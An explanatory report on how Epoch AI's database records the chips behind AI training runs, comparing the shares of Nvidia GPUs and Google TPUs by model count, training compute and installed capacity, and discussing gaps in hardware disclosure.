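# Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs in the public record of large AI training runs

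## How does a chip get into Epoch AI's records?

Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps a public database of AI models from the 1950s to today. For each model, its staff record, as far as they can find out, who built it, how large it is, how much computation its training took and which chips it was trained on. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) appear most often in those records, followed by Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are used mainly by Google's own laboratories.

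Such a ranking is easy to misread because a chip's share can mean the share of models that used it, the share of all training computation that ran on it, or its share of the computing power that companies have installed. Readers need to know how an entry is made to tell which of these a number measures and how far to trust it.

### Training runs and the chips behind them

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run fits those parameters to data, almost entirely through multiplication and addition. Each of these calculations is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

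Large AI models take too much computation to train on a single chip. Meta published unusually full details about Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that it released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's main training took 1,720,320 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, so one A100 would have needed 196 years. *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the fields in its database, lists the run as 1,000 chips working for 1,728 hours, or 72 days. Later runs are bigger. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google joined several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, in more than one data centre, for its Gemini 2.5 model.

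GPUs and TPUs are both accelerators, chips suited to the arithmetic of machine learning. Nvidia's GPUs descend from graphics hardware and remain general parallel processors, while Google designed the TPU for machine learning from the start. At a high level, the two are similar. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, written at Google, describes a modern GPU as a collection of cores that specialise in multiplying matrices, attached to fast memory, and the same description fits a TPU.

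Nvidia's GPUs have many small cores, while Google's TPUs have a few large ones. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) counts 528 independent arithmetic units in an Nvidia H100, which has 132 cores of four parts each, and eight in Google's TPU v5p. (Nvidia's "Tensor Core" is a matrix unit inside a core, while Google's "TensorCore" is the whole core.) Many small units give a programmer flexibility but make the chip's top speed harder to reach. Jouppi and colleagues prefer fewer, larger cores, and borrow a line from the supercomputer designer Seymour Cray about ploughing a field with "two strong oxen or 1024 chickens". They work at Google, so they are hardly neutral.

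The TPU's central component is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that is 128 by 128 in most generations. As How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* explains, the chip loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid and then streams data through it. Each cell multiplies the two numbers that meet there, adds the sum arriving from the cell above and passes the result down. Fetching and control take up very little of the chip. The wiring between chips is also simple. Each TPU links directly only to its four or six nearest neighbours, which is cheap and extends to very large groups, up to 9,216 chips in the 2025 generation, Ironwood. By contrast, up to 256 H100s can be networked so that any chip reaches any other in one hop.

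Because TPU hardware is simple, software has to do more of the work. Google's XLA compiler must translate a model's calculations into machine code in advance, and Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* advises against TPUs for models with custom operations in the main training loop or data whose dimensions keep changing. Google recommends GPUs for models with many custom operations. TPU code is usually written in JAX, also from Google, whereas much of the field uses PyTorch, which came from Meta. Using PyTorch on TPUs is getting easier. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported PyTorch versions of two widely used programs for TPUs that need little rewriting, though both programs run finished models rather than train them.

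Which chips appear in the records also depends on who can get them. Nvidia sells its GPUs to anyone export rules allow, and cloud companies, including Google, rent them out. Meta trained Llama 2 on Nvidia GPUs in its own clusters. For years, outsiders could only rent TPUs from Google Cloud. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet still kept most TPUs for its own use or for rental. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by the third quarter, sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud business. If the record of a model from before 2026 lists a TPU, then almost certainly either Google trained the model or someone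 else trained it in Google's data centres.

### The database and its subsets

The database began as the data for a research paper. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found that it doubled roughly every six months after about 2010. By November 2026 the database had grown to 3,731 records, according to Epoch AI's documentation.

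Epoch AI includes a model in its records only if the model has reliable documentation, learns, and was actually trained. *Inclusion*, which sets out these rules, gives two examples from the 1950s. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, an early learning machine, is included, while a theoretical work on the same kind of system is excluded because nobody trained anything. When a developer releases a family of models in several sizes, staff prefer to record the version that used the most compute, so the number of records does not show how many training runs took place, let alone how many chips were used.

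Three subsets matter for what follows, and the definitions of two of them wobble.

Epoch AI's records include 1,128 *notable models*. A model qualifies if it was the best of its time at a task of genuine interest, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant, was expensive to train, or has been heavily cited by other researchers. Epoch AI's staff can also admit a model at their discretion. Training counts as expensive if it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. The citation threshold is 5,000 in the inclusion rules but 1,000 on Epoch AI's main page for the database. The lower threshold would admit many more academic papers.

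*Large-scale models* are those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a fixed threshold that some AI regulations also use. The field that marks them is positive for 521 records, including some models that may not have crossed the threshold.

*Frontier models* are those near the top by training compute on the day of their release, so the threshold rises as models grow. The guide to the fields sets the cutoff at the top five, while the main page and the documentation's overview, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), set it at the top ten. A May 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a clarification of this criterion, but both versions are still published. Anyone who quotes a chip's share of "frontier models" should state which definition it is based on, and anyone who wants to reproduce a count is safer using the labels in the downloadable data than the definitions.

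### From source to entry

Epoch AI runs an automated Google search for new models every week, and its staff add others they find in news coverage, conference proceedings, literature reviews and the announcements of large laboratories. It aims to enter the most prominent releases within days, but obscure ones may wait for months.

Each record links to its best source, ideally a paper, preprint or technical report, but otherwise an announcement or news article. For Llama 2, the source is the paper by Touvron and colleagues, who state that both clusters they used ran on Nvidia A100s and later give the type as "A100-80GB".

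Epoch AI then matches that phrase to a second database, a list of more than 180 accelerators. It built the list from the chips that appeared in its records of notable models, then added other hardware clearly made for the same purpose. The list treats the H100 on a plug-in PCIe card and the H100 on Nvidia's SXM server module as two different chips because their speeds differ. In the Llama 2 record, the training hardware field reads "NVIDIA A100 SXM4 80 GB". Meta's phrase doesn't include "SXM4", but the addition is consistent with Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which advises assuming the server version rather than the PCIe card when a model was trained on a large cluster. The choice of version doesn't affect a comparison of Nvidia with Google, since Nvidia is the manufacturer of both. The field can also hold several chips, so a model whose developer used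 two types counts under both.

Often the source names no chip, and the hardware field is empty for most records. To estimate training compute in these cases, staff may have to assume the hardware based on the institution and the year. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of assuming that Google used the TPU generation of the time. That is a sensible guess about any one model, but it is a rule for estimating compute. If staff also used it to fill in the hardware field, the finding that Google trains on TPUs would partly reflect their own assumption.

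To let readers check an entry, staff record the evidence and arithmetic behind it in free-text notes fields and give its numbers a confidence label: "Confident" means accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Since 2024 these ranges have been 90% confidence intervals, so about one value in ten should fall outside its range even if the staff judge perfectly. In Epoch AI's examples, MedBERT, a medical language model, is "Likely" because its developers reported one week on one Nvidia V100 but not the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is "Speculative" because its estimate rests on secondhand reports of its hardware and training time.

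The label describes whichever is least certain of the training compute, parameter count and dataset size, but does not cover the chip. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 among the models trained on the 40 GB version of the A100 based on those secondhand reports, and the label does not distinguish that entry from one based on a developer's explicit statement.

### Two estimates of the same run

The chip matters to the rest of the record because it gives one of the two main ways of estimating training compute when a developer has not published the figure:

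training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends heavily on the number format. An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit formats common in AI training, but only 1.9 × 10^13 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a sixteenth as many. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a run achieves. It is always well below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI treats 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

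For Llama 2 70B the first two terms come together as GPU-hours, which need a factor of 3,600 to become seconds. Epoch AI's staff assumed a utilisation of 0.40:

311.84 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP

The second method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model itself requires. When a language model processes one token (a word or a piece of one), each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six per parameter per token. Touvron and colleagues trained on 2 trillion tokens:

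6 × (70 × 10^9 parameters) × (2 × 10^12 tokens) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The two results differ by about 9%, which is surprisingly close given that the utilisation of 0.40 was an assumption. A utilisation of 0.43 would have made them equal. Even the ends of the usual range, 0.3 and 0.5, give 5.8 × 10^23 and 9.7 × 10^23, well within the factor of 3 that "Confident" allows. The value in the Llama 2 record begins with the digits 8.1, as does the average of the two results.

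Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because that method doesn't require guessing utilisation. (For some models with neither kind of detail, it uses benchmark scores to infer compute from models that perform about as well.) The numbers of parameters and training tokens are enough for a good estimate of training compute, so a record can include a reliable compute figure without any information about the chips used.

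## How large are the Nvidia and TPU shares, and who trains on TPUs?

Nvidia's GPUs make up just over half of the entries in Epoch AI's count of notable models by chip, and Google's TPUs make up a fifth. Among entries that list a specific chip, the split is 72% to 28%. Measured by training compute instead of number of models, Nvidia's share is about 90% among the very largest models with a known chip, though that figure depends heavily on a single model.

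### Notable models by chip

Epoch AI's count runs to August 2025. It has a line for each of six chips and one for all the others. Because the count is cumulative, reading it at the end of 2022 splits it into two periods:

| Chip | Maker | To end of 2022 | 2023 to August 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 38 | 47 | 85 |
| V100 | Nvidia | 58 | 10 | 68 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 0 | 24 | 24 |
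| P100 | Nvidia | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| TPU v3 | Google | 42 | 2 | 44 |
| TPU v4 | Google | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Other | Various | 66 | 24 | 90 |
| All entries | | 222 | 120 | 342 |

Epoch AI counts entries by chip, so each maker's total here is the sum of its chip counts. The four Nvidia chips account for 182 of the 342 entries (85 + 68 + 24 + 5), or 53%. The two TPU generations account for 70 (44 + 26), or 20%. Excluding "other", 252 entries remain, of which 72% used Nvidia chips and 28% used TPUs.

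The 90 entries under "Other" include chips from more than one maker. Of these, 39 date from before mid-2017, when the first named chip, Nvidia's P100, appears in the count, and many are probably older Nvidia cards. The later entries could include Nvidia's H800 (which DeepSeek used for its V3 model), Google's TPU v5p or Huawei's Ascend chips, none of which has its own line. The 53% and 20% shares are therefore both minimums.

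One model can account for several entries because its record can list several chips. Reka AI trained Reka Core on both A100s and H100s, so the model would count as two Nvidia entries.

The A100 and V100 lead partly because they have had years to accumulate models. Epoch AI estimated that the H100 had outsold the A100 by late 2023 and thought it might become the most popular GPU for training. The H100 is now the most popular among newer models, having gained 23 entries since the start of 2024, compared with 13 for the A100.

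### Has the TPU share fallen?

Up to the end of 2022, TPUs accounted for 55 of the 156 entries with a named chip, or 35%. From 2023 to August 2025, they accounted for 15 of 96, or 16%. The TPU share therefore appears to have more than halved.

Part of that fall comes from which chips the count lists by name. The TPU v3 and v4 together gained 16 entries in 2022, nine in 2023, six in 2024 and none in 2025. Google still trained on TPUs in 2025. It used the TPU v5p for Gemma 3 27B, released that March, and also used TPUs for Gemini 2.5. The count can only list such models under "other".

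The "other" category gained 24 entries after 2022, some of which could be TPUs. The TPU share for the later period would be 15 of 120 (13%) if none of them were TPUs and 39 of 120 (33%) if all of them were.

The TPU share for the earlier period is also uncertain. Excluding the 39 entries from before mid-2017, "other" had 27 entries by the end of 2022, so the TPU share for those years was between 30% (55 of 183) and 45% (82 of 183). This range barely overlaps with the later one. For the share to have held steady, nearly all the later "other" entries would have to be TPUs and almost none of the earlier ones, even though the TPU v2 of 2017 also has no line of its own. The TPU share of recorded models therefore probably fell, but perhaps by much less than half.

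It is harder to tell whether Google's share of actual training fell. Other developers were training more. The named Nvidia chips gained 30 entries in 2022 and 45 in 2023, which would have reduced Google's share even if Google had trained as much as before. But the number of new TPU entries also fell. Google may have trained fewer notable models on the v3 and v4, or it may have disclosed less about them. The count cannot distinguish between these explanations because it excludes models with no recorded chip.

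### The largest training runs

All these figures cover notable models, and most large-scale models are not notable. In *CPSC 573 Final Project*, a report on cleaning Epoch AI's data, University of Calgary student Malik (2026) found 491 models in the large-scale file and 981 in the notable file, with 157 in both.

Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models*, a table whose newest entries date from March 2025, ranks models by training compute and gives their chips where known. Counting its top rows by maker gives:

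| Training compute | Models | Nvidia only | TPU | Nvidia and Huawei | No chip recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^25 FLOP | 20 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | 90 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 45 |

This count includes only models down to 10^24 FLOP, ten times the large-scale threshold, so it omits smaller large-scale models, for which the split may be different. Half the models in each row have no recorded chip. Of the 45 with a recorded chip, 71% used only Nvidia chips and 27% used TPUs, almost exactly the split among notable models.

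Some entries also rest on fairly weak evidence. The records for GPT-4 and Mistral Large both rely on outsiders, and the Mistral Large record quotes a commentator "assuming this is on H100s".

Several records can also include the compute of the same large training run. Google's Flan-PaLM, U-PaLM and Minerva are all further-trained versions of PaLM, and each record includes PaLM's 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia's three NVLM models are each listed at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but nearly all of it comes from Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, for which the table lists no chip. Nvidia's own contribution, on 128 H100s, was under 2% of the total. Excluding every record that extends an already trained language model removes eight from the Nvidia column and four from the TPU column, leaving 24 and 8, so the ratio hardly changes.

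Nvidia's share is larger when measured by compute instead of by number of models. The eight models above 10^25 FLOP trained on Nvidia GPUs add up to about 6.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and the two trained on TPUs, both versions of Gemini, add up to about 6.6 × 10^25, a split of 90% to 10%. But xAI's Grok-3, which the company trained on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, accounts for 4.6 × 10^26 of the Nvidia total. Without Grok-3, the split is 68% to 32%, which gives TPUs a larger share than the count of models does.

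This share is a poor basis for any general claim because removing one model can change it by 22 percentage points, and the estimates behind it are rough. The larger Gemini estimate, 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, is labelled "Speculative", so it could be wrong by a factor of 30. The top of the table is also out of date, because Epoch AI now lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

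### Who trains on TPUs

Google's own laboratories trained 11 of the 12 TPU models above 10^24 FLOP. The exception is Apple's AFM-server, a language model for the company's Apple Intelligence features. The following table leaves out the three later versions of PaLM:

| Model | Developer | Released | TPU | Chips recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | v4 | 57,000 (estimate) |
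| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | February 2024 | v4 | None given |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | v4 | None given |
| AFM-server | Apple | July 2024 | v4 | 8,192 |
| PaLM | Google Research | April 2022 | v4 | 6,144 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | v5p | 6,144 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google DeepMind | June 2024 | v5p | 6,144 |
| FLAN 137B | Google Research | September 2021 | v3 | None given |
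| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | v4 | None given |

Google has sometimes disclosed these runs in detail. The record for PaLM lists 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours, then 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, and a utilisation of 46%. DeepMind's Gopher, a 2021 language model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, used 4,096 TPU v3 chips.

Apple is just as specific, reporting that it trained AFM-server "from scratch for 6.3T tokens on 8192 TPUv4 chips", in a passage quoted in Epoch AI's record. Training took an estimated 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than PaLM. Like other outside users before 2026, Apple almost certainly used chips in Google's data centres.

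Apple is the only company outside Google in this part of the table, but it may not be the only large outside user of TPUs. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) audited the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found that Google and a few others used TPUs. The paper also includes a map of laboratories and chips, based on public reports, that connects Meta and others with TPUs. Such reports can show that a company has access to TPUs without showing which models, if any, it trained on them. Reports also connect OpenAI and Anthropic with TPUs, but neither company says which chips it used for which model.

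### Mixed runs and other makers

A few developers have trained a single model on chips from two makers. Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory used both Nvidia V100s and Huawei Ascend 910s for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a December 2021 language model with 260 billion parameters. Its record lists 1,920 chips in total but not how many came from each maker, so there is no way to split its 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP between them.

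Amazon trained Nova Pro on both its own Trainium accelerators and Nvidia hardware, according to the Epoch AI data that Ríos and colleagues used. The chip field for Nova Pro is empty in the March 2025 table, so Epoch AI seems to have filled it in later. Amazon's previous large model, Titan, is recorded as using only Nvidia chips, with 13,760 A100s running for 48 days.

More developers in China are turning to domestic chips, but few say so in the documents that accompany their models. Among well-known laboratories, Ríos and colleagues found that only Zhipu AI disclosed using such chips, in its case Huawei's Ascend. DeepSeek trained V3 entirely on Nvidia hardware and reportedly used both Nvidia and Huawei chips for V4, but its model cards and technical reports do not mention training on Ascend. Some information about Ascend training appears only in Chinese-language announcements.

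Some models have also been trained on chips from smaller makers. Cerebras trained its Cerebras-GPT models on its own chips, and BLOOMChat, a chat model, was trained on SambaNova hardware. Ríos and colleagues know of both cases, but their audit tracks neither maker.

### Downloaded models and research papers

The Hugging Face audit is the main outside check on Epoch AI's count. Ríos and colleagues took the 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May 2026 and found signs of Nvidia hardware in 1,581 of the 3,876 they report on, or 41%. At least 40% had no sign of any chip, so Nvidia appears in at least 68% of the models with some sign of one, close to its 72% in Epoch AI's count.

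The agreement is weaker support than it looks because of how the audit identifies chips. For each model, a program collects up to three documents: the model card (the description on Hugging Face), the linked research paper and the GitHub code repository. It searches them for words associated with 14 chip makers. A strong signal can be enough to identify the chip. If the signals are weaker, the program uses a language model to decide.

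For Nvidia, the strong signals include "cuda", the name of the company's software for programming its GPUs, while chip names such as A100 and H100 rank only as medium. Chip names are better evidence of training. Model cards and repositories often include code for running the finished model, and that code commonly mentions CUDA because so many users have Nvidia GPUs. The mention shows only that the code can run on Nvidia chips, so a model that Google trained on TPUs could be counted in Nvidia's total.

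Some models trained on GPUs could also be miscounted as TPU models, because one of the strong signals for TPUs is a function in Google's JAX, which also runs on GPUs. But CUDA is much more common in published code, so 1,581 is probably too high a count of models with real evidence of Nvidia training. The number actually trained on Nvidia chips could still be higher than that, because many models have no signal at all.

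The audit also covers a different set of models. It ranks them by downloads, which favours small models that people can run themselves. It leaves out models that can't be downloaded, including Gemini, which accounts for most of Google's largest TPU runs.

Nvidia's lead over TPUs is far larger in research papers than among Epoch AI's notable models with a named chip, where the ratio is 2.6 to 1. The State of AI Compute Index, from the publishing arm of the investment firm Air Street Capital and the search company Zeta Alpha, counts AI papers by the chips they mention. For 2023, Air Street Press (2024) found over 29,000 papers that used Nvidia hardware and 167 that used TPUs, a ratio of more than 170 to 1.

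The gap has not closed since. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 44,715 Nvidia mentions for 2026 out of 49,339 for all the accelerators it tracks, or 91%, and a 7% drop in TPU mentions from 2025. The projection is based on actual counts through June 1.

Most of these papers don't describe large training runs. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, accounts for 6,557 of the projected mentions, and Apple's chips have more than twice as many as AMD's. Air Street Press calls paper citations "a poor measure of private, API-mediated, or closed-lab usage". Google's largest TPU runs are usage of this kind. Gemini 1.0 Ultra may have used 57,000 TPUs, but a paper about it would add no more to the index than one about an experiment on a single gaming card.

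## What is missing, and could it change the ranking?

Epoch AI names the developer in 98% of its 3,731 model records but lists training hardware in 1,199 (32%). It gives the number of chips for 860 models (23%) and a utilisation figure for only 63.

Coverage is slightly better for notable closed models, whose parameters the public can't download. Ríos and colleagues calculate in their Hugging Face audit that Epoch AI lists the hardware for 38% of them. The share disclosed by developers themselves must be lower, because some entries, such as GPT-4's, rest on secondhand reports. Even for open models, the information is often missing. Ríos and colleagues could not recover any sign of the chips used for more than 40% of the widely downloaded models in their audit.

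These gaps could matter because the models with a recorded chip aren't a random sample. Nvidia's 72% share comes from 252 entries. A random sample of that size would usually be right to within about six percentage points, but the error here could be larger.

### Why the gaps are not random

Both disclosure and the choice of chip vary with how openly a developer releases its models, when it trained them and how large they are.

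Open models probably increase Nvidia's share of the public record, because developers that release a model's parameters usually also publish a description or technical report, which is where chips get named, and most of these developers use Nvidia GPUs. Google's largest TPU runs produced closed models. But Google discloses more than most other developers of closed models, perhaps because it rents out TPUs and models trained on them help to advertise them. A laboratory that trains on another company's chips does not have this motive. It is therefore hard to say which chipmaker the record favours overall.

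Google, at least, has become less specific about its training runs. It described the PaLM run in detail in 2022, but the 2024 record for Gemini 1.5 Pro gives only the TPU generation. Large laboratories also have more chips to choose from now, including Amazon's Trainium. If disclosure keeps falling, the records will increasingly describe an older market.

Half of the models above 10^24 FLOP have a recorded chip, compared with a third of all records, presumably because Epoch AI's staff and journalists look harder at large models. But the companies that can afford the largest runs are also the most likely to design their own chips or rent several kinds, which can make it harder to tell which chip trained a given model. Ríos and colleagues found public reports linking OpenAI and Anthropic to TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and Trainium. Neither company says which chips trained which models, so even a complete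 list of their suppliers would not fill in the hardware field for a single model.

### How far the missing models could move the shares

Simple arithmetic gives the limits. Suppose that a fraction *d* of models have a known chip and that a share *s* of those used Nvidia. Nvidia's true share is lowest if none of the remaining models used its chips and highest if all of them did:

lowest share = d × s

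highest share = d × s + (1 − d)

With *d* = 0.38, Nvidia's share (*s* = 0.72) lies between 27% and 89%, and the TPU share (*s* = 0.28) lies between 11% and 73%. The ranges overlap so much that it's impossible to tell from the records alone which maker comes first among closed models.

This example is only illustrative, since its two inputs come from different samples. The 38% covers closed notable models, while the 72% to 28% split covers both open and closed models and excludes chips in the "other" category. TPUs could well have a larger share among closed models with a known chip.

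Assuming every undisclosed model was trained on either Nvidia GPUs or TPUs, TPUs would rank first only if they had trained more than about 63% of those models. To determine the ranking without any assumption about the undisclosed models, *d* would have to exceed 69%, nearly twice its present value.

### What is known about particular laboratories

A good deal of outside evidence indicates which chips the main closed laboratories use, but it covers whole companies rather than single models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five laboratories were using in December 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the estimates and gives most of the evidence on chip types.

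A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an Nvidia H100. One of Google's Ironwood TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A TPU v4 counts as only about 0.14, based on the figures in Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. The 57,000 TPUs that may have trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra therefore come to about 7,900 H100-equivalents, compared with the 100,000 H100s in xAI's cluster for Grok-3.

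The conversion uses the chips' rated speeds and ignores differences in memory and software. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck, and less accurate for running finished models, which depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory.

| Laboratory | Millions of H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Nvidia |
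| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Trainium2, Nvidia and TPU |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Nvidia, some AMD |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Nvidia |

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, which has disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Nvidia's annual report also mentions a "meaningful amount" of revenue from cloud services bought by "one AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself.

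Anthropic's chip use is harder to estimate. The estimate of its total capacity starts from a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips drew about half of Anthropic's power, based largely on the size of a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. Epoch AI does not estimate how the other half was split between Nvidia and Google chips.

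These figures allow a rough test of the ranking. To favor TPUs, we can assume that DeepMind used nothing else and that all of Anthropic's chips other than Trainium2 were TPUs. TPUs then supply about 2.2 million of the five laboratories' 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 36%. Nvidia supplies about 3.2 million, or 52%, if we count all of OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's chips and 80% of Meta's, which is Nvidia's share of the chips that Meta owns. TPUs would match Nvidia only if DeepMind's true figure were at the very top of its range.

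This test measures computing power used for all purposes, and a count of models could give a different result because some laboratories release far more models than others. Still, the test makes a reversal unlikely. Few companies besides Google trained on TPUs before 2026, so for TPUs to account for 63% of the undisclosed closed models, Google would have to have developed most of them. But Google has disclosed that it used TPUs for many of its closed models, including several versions of Gemini, so those models are not in the undisclosed group. Nvidia therefore probably ranks first among closed models too, at least up to 2025, but by an unknown margin.

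### Who makes the chips and who owns them

The ranking by installed capacity depends on whether chips are counted by maker or by owner. Google was the largest owner of AI computing power at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to its TPUs. Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, with 3.7 million in TPUs and 1.2 million in Nvidia GPUs. But Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by then, over three times the TPU total.

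Google can own the most AI compute even if Nvidia supplies most of it, because Google holds nearly all the TPUs while Nvidia's chips go to many buyers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft provided about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta about 13%, and Amazon and Google about 9% each.

TPU production has since grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's figure.

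Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares Google directly with Nvidia for the last quarter of 2025. It lists 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, or 65.5% of the total for five makers, and 976,000 for Google. AMD, Amazon and Huawei together account for fewer than 600,000.

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough estimate of its shipments in mid-2026. Its data-centre division took in about $62 billion in the quarter ending in January 2026 and $89 billion in the quarter ending in July, the latter according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). If each dollar still bought the same computing power, Nvidia shipped about 4.2 million H100-equivalents in the July quarter. That assumption is reasonable because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, as Epoch AI notes. The July quarter also seems to match Broadcom's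 third financial quarter, which ends around the beginning of August. On these figures, Nvidia's lead over TPUs in new chips shrank from about 3 to 1 to a little over 2 to 1.

### From revenue to chips

No maker regularly publishes how many chips it sells, so nearly all these figures are estimates. The estimates for TPUs involve more guesswork than those for Nvidia.

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. To estimate how many chips of each type it has sold, Epoch AI divides that revenue among the types, using the company's comments to investors, and then divides each part by an average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

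For TPUs, Epoch AI has to start from Broadcom's revenue:

number of TPUs = Broadcom's AI chip revenue × share from custom accelerators × Google's share of those ÷ average price

In 2025 the first term was about $20 billion, the second about 65% and the third perhaps 90%, so Google spent roughly $12 billion. The price per chip is harder to estimate because Google doesn't disclose what it pays. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the components, which is about $5,000 for an Ironwood chip, and assumes that Broadcom keeps around 60% of the selling price as gross profit. The price would then be about $12,500, close to Epoch AI's own median of $12,000. The previous generation, the v6e, costs Google only about $4,100, so the result also depends on how many of each Broadcom made. Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate that split.

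New information can change the estimates substantially. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's profits and the mix of TPU generations. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing power by 36%. Two months later, it cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had published its own figure.

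Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. If Nvidia's figure were 1.5 times too high and the TPU figure 1.5 times too low, Nvidia would still have led in late 2025, when its estimated lead was 3 to 1. The same errors would put TPUs slightly ahead in mid-2026, when Nvidia's estimated lead was smaller.

### Why capacity is not training share

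Even perfect chip counts wouldn't show how much training ran on each kind, partly because some chips are not running yet. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of 2025, because new ones take months to install.

Many of the other chips are used for something else. About half of Google's computing power for machine learning serves its cloud business, which includes renting chips to other companies, including Anthropic. Google also needs chips for search, advertising and translation. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind had 46% of Google's working chips, with a range of 32% to 67%. Meta likewise uses a large part of its fleet to recommend posts and advertisements. Together, the five laboratories in the table used 6.1 million H100-equivalents when Nvidia and Google alone had produced almost 17 million.

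Much of a laboratory's computing power goes to answering users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving its products. At least in 2024, most of the research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that appear in the database. So perhaps 870,000 of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents were for research, and probably only a minority of those were training a model that anyone would record.

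A company can also train on one kind of chip and serve users on another. Google makes some TPU generations, including the v5e and v6e, mainly for serving, so its installed capacity includes chips that may not be used for large training runs.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's TPU purchases

The evidence about particular laboratories mostly describes 2025, and it is going out of date as Google's competitors acquire TPUs of their own.

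Anthropic made the first announcement. *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (October 2025) set out a plan to use up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. If all one million were Ironwood chips, they would amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice Anthropic's estimated total capacity at the end of 2025. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion TPU order (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

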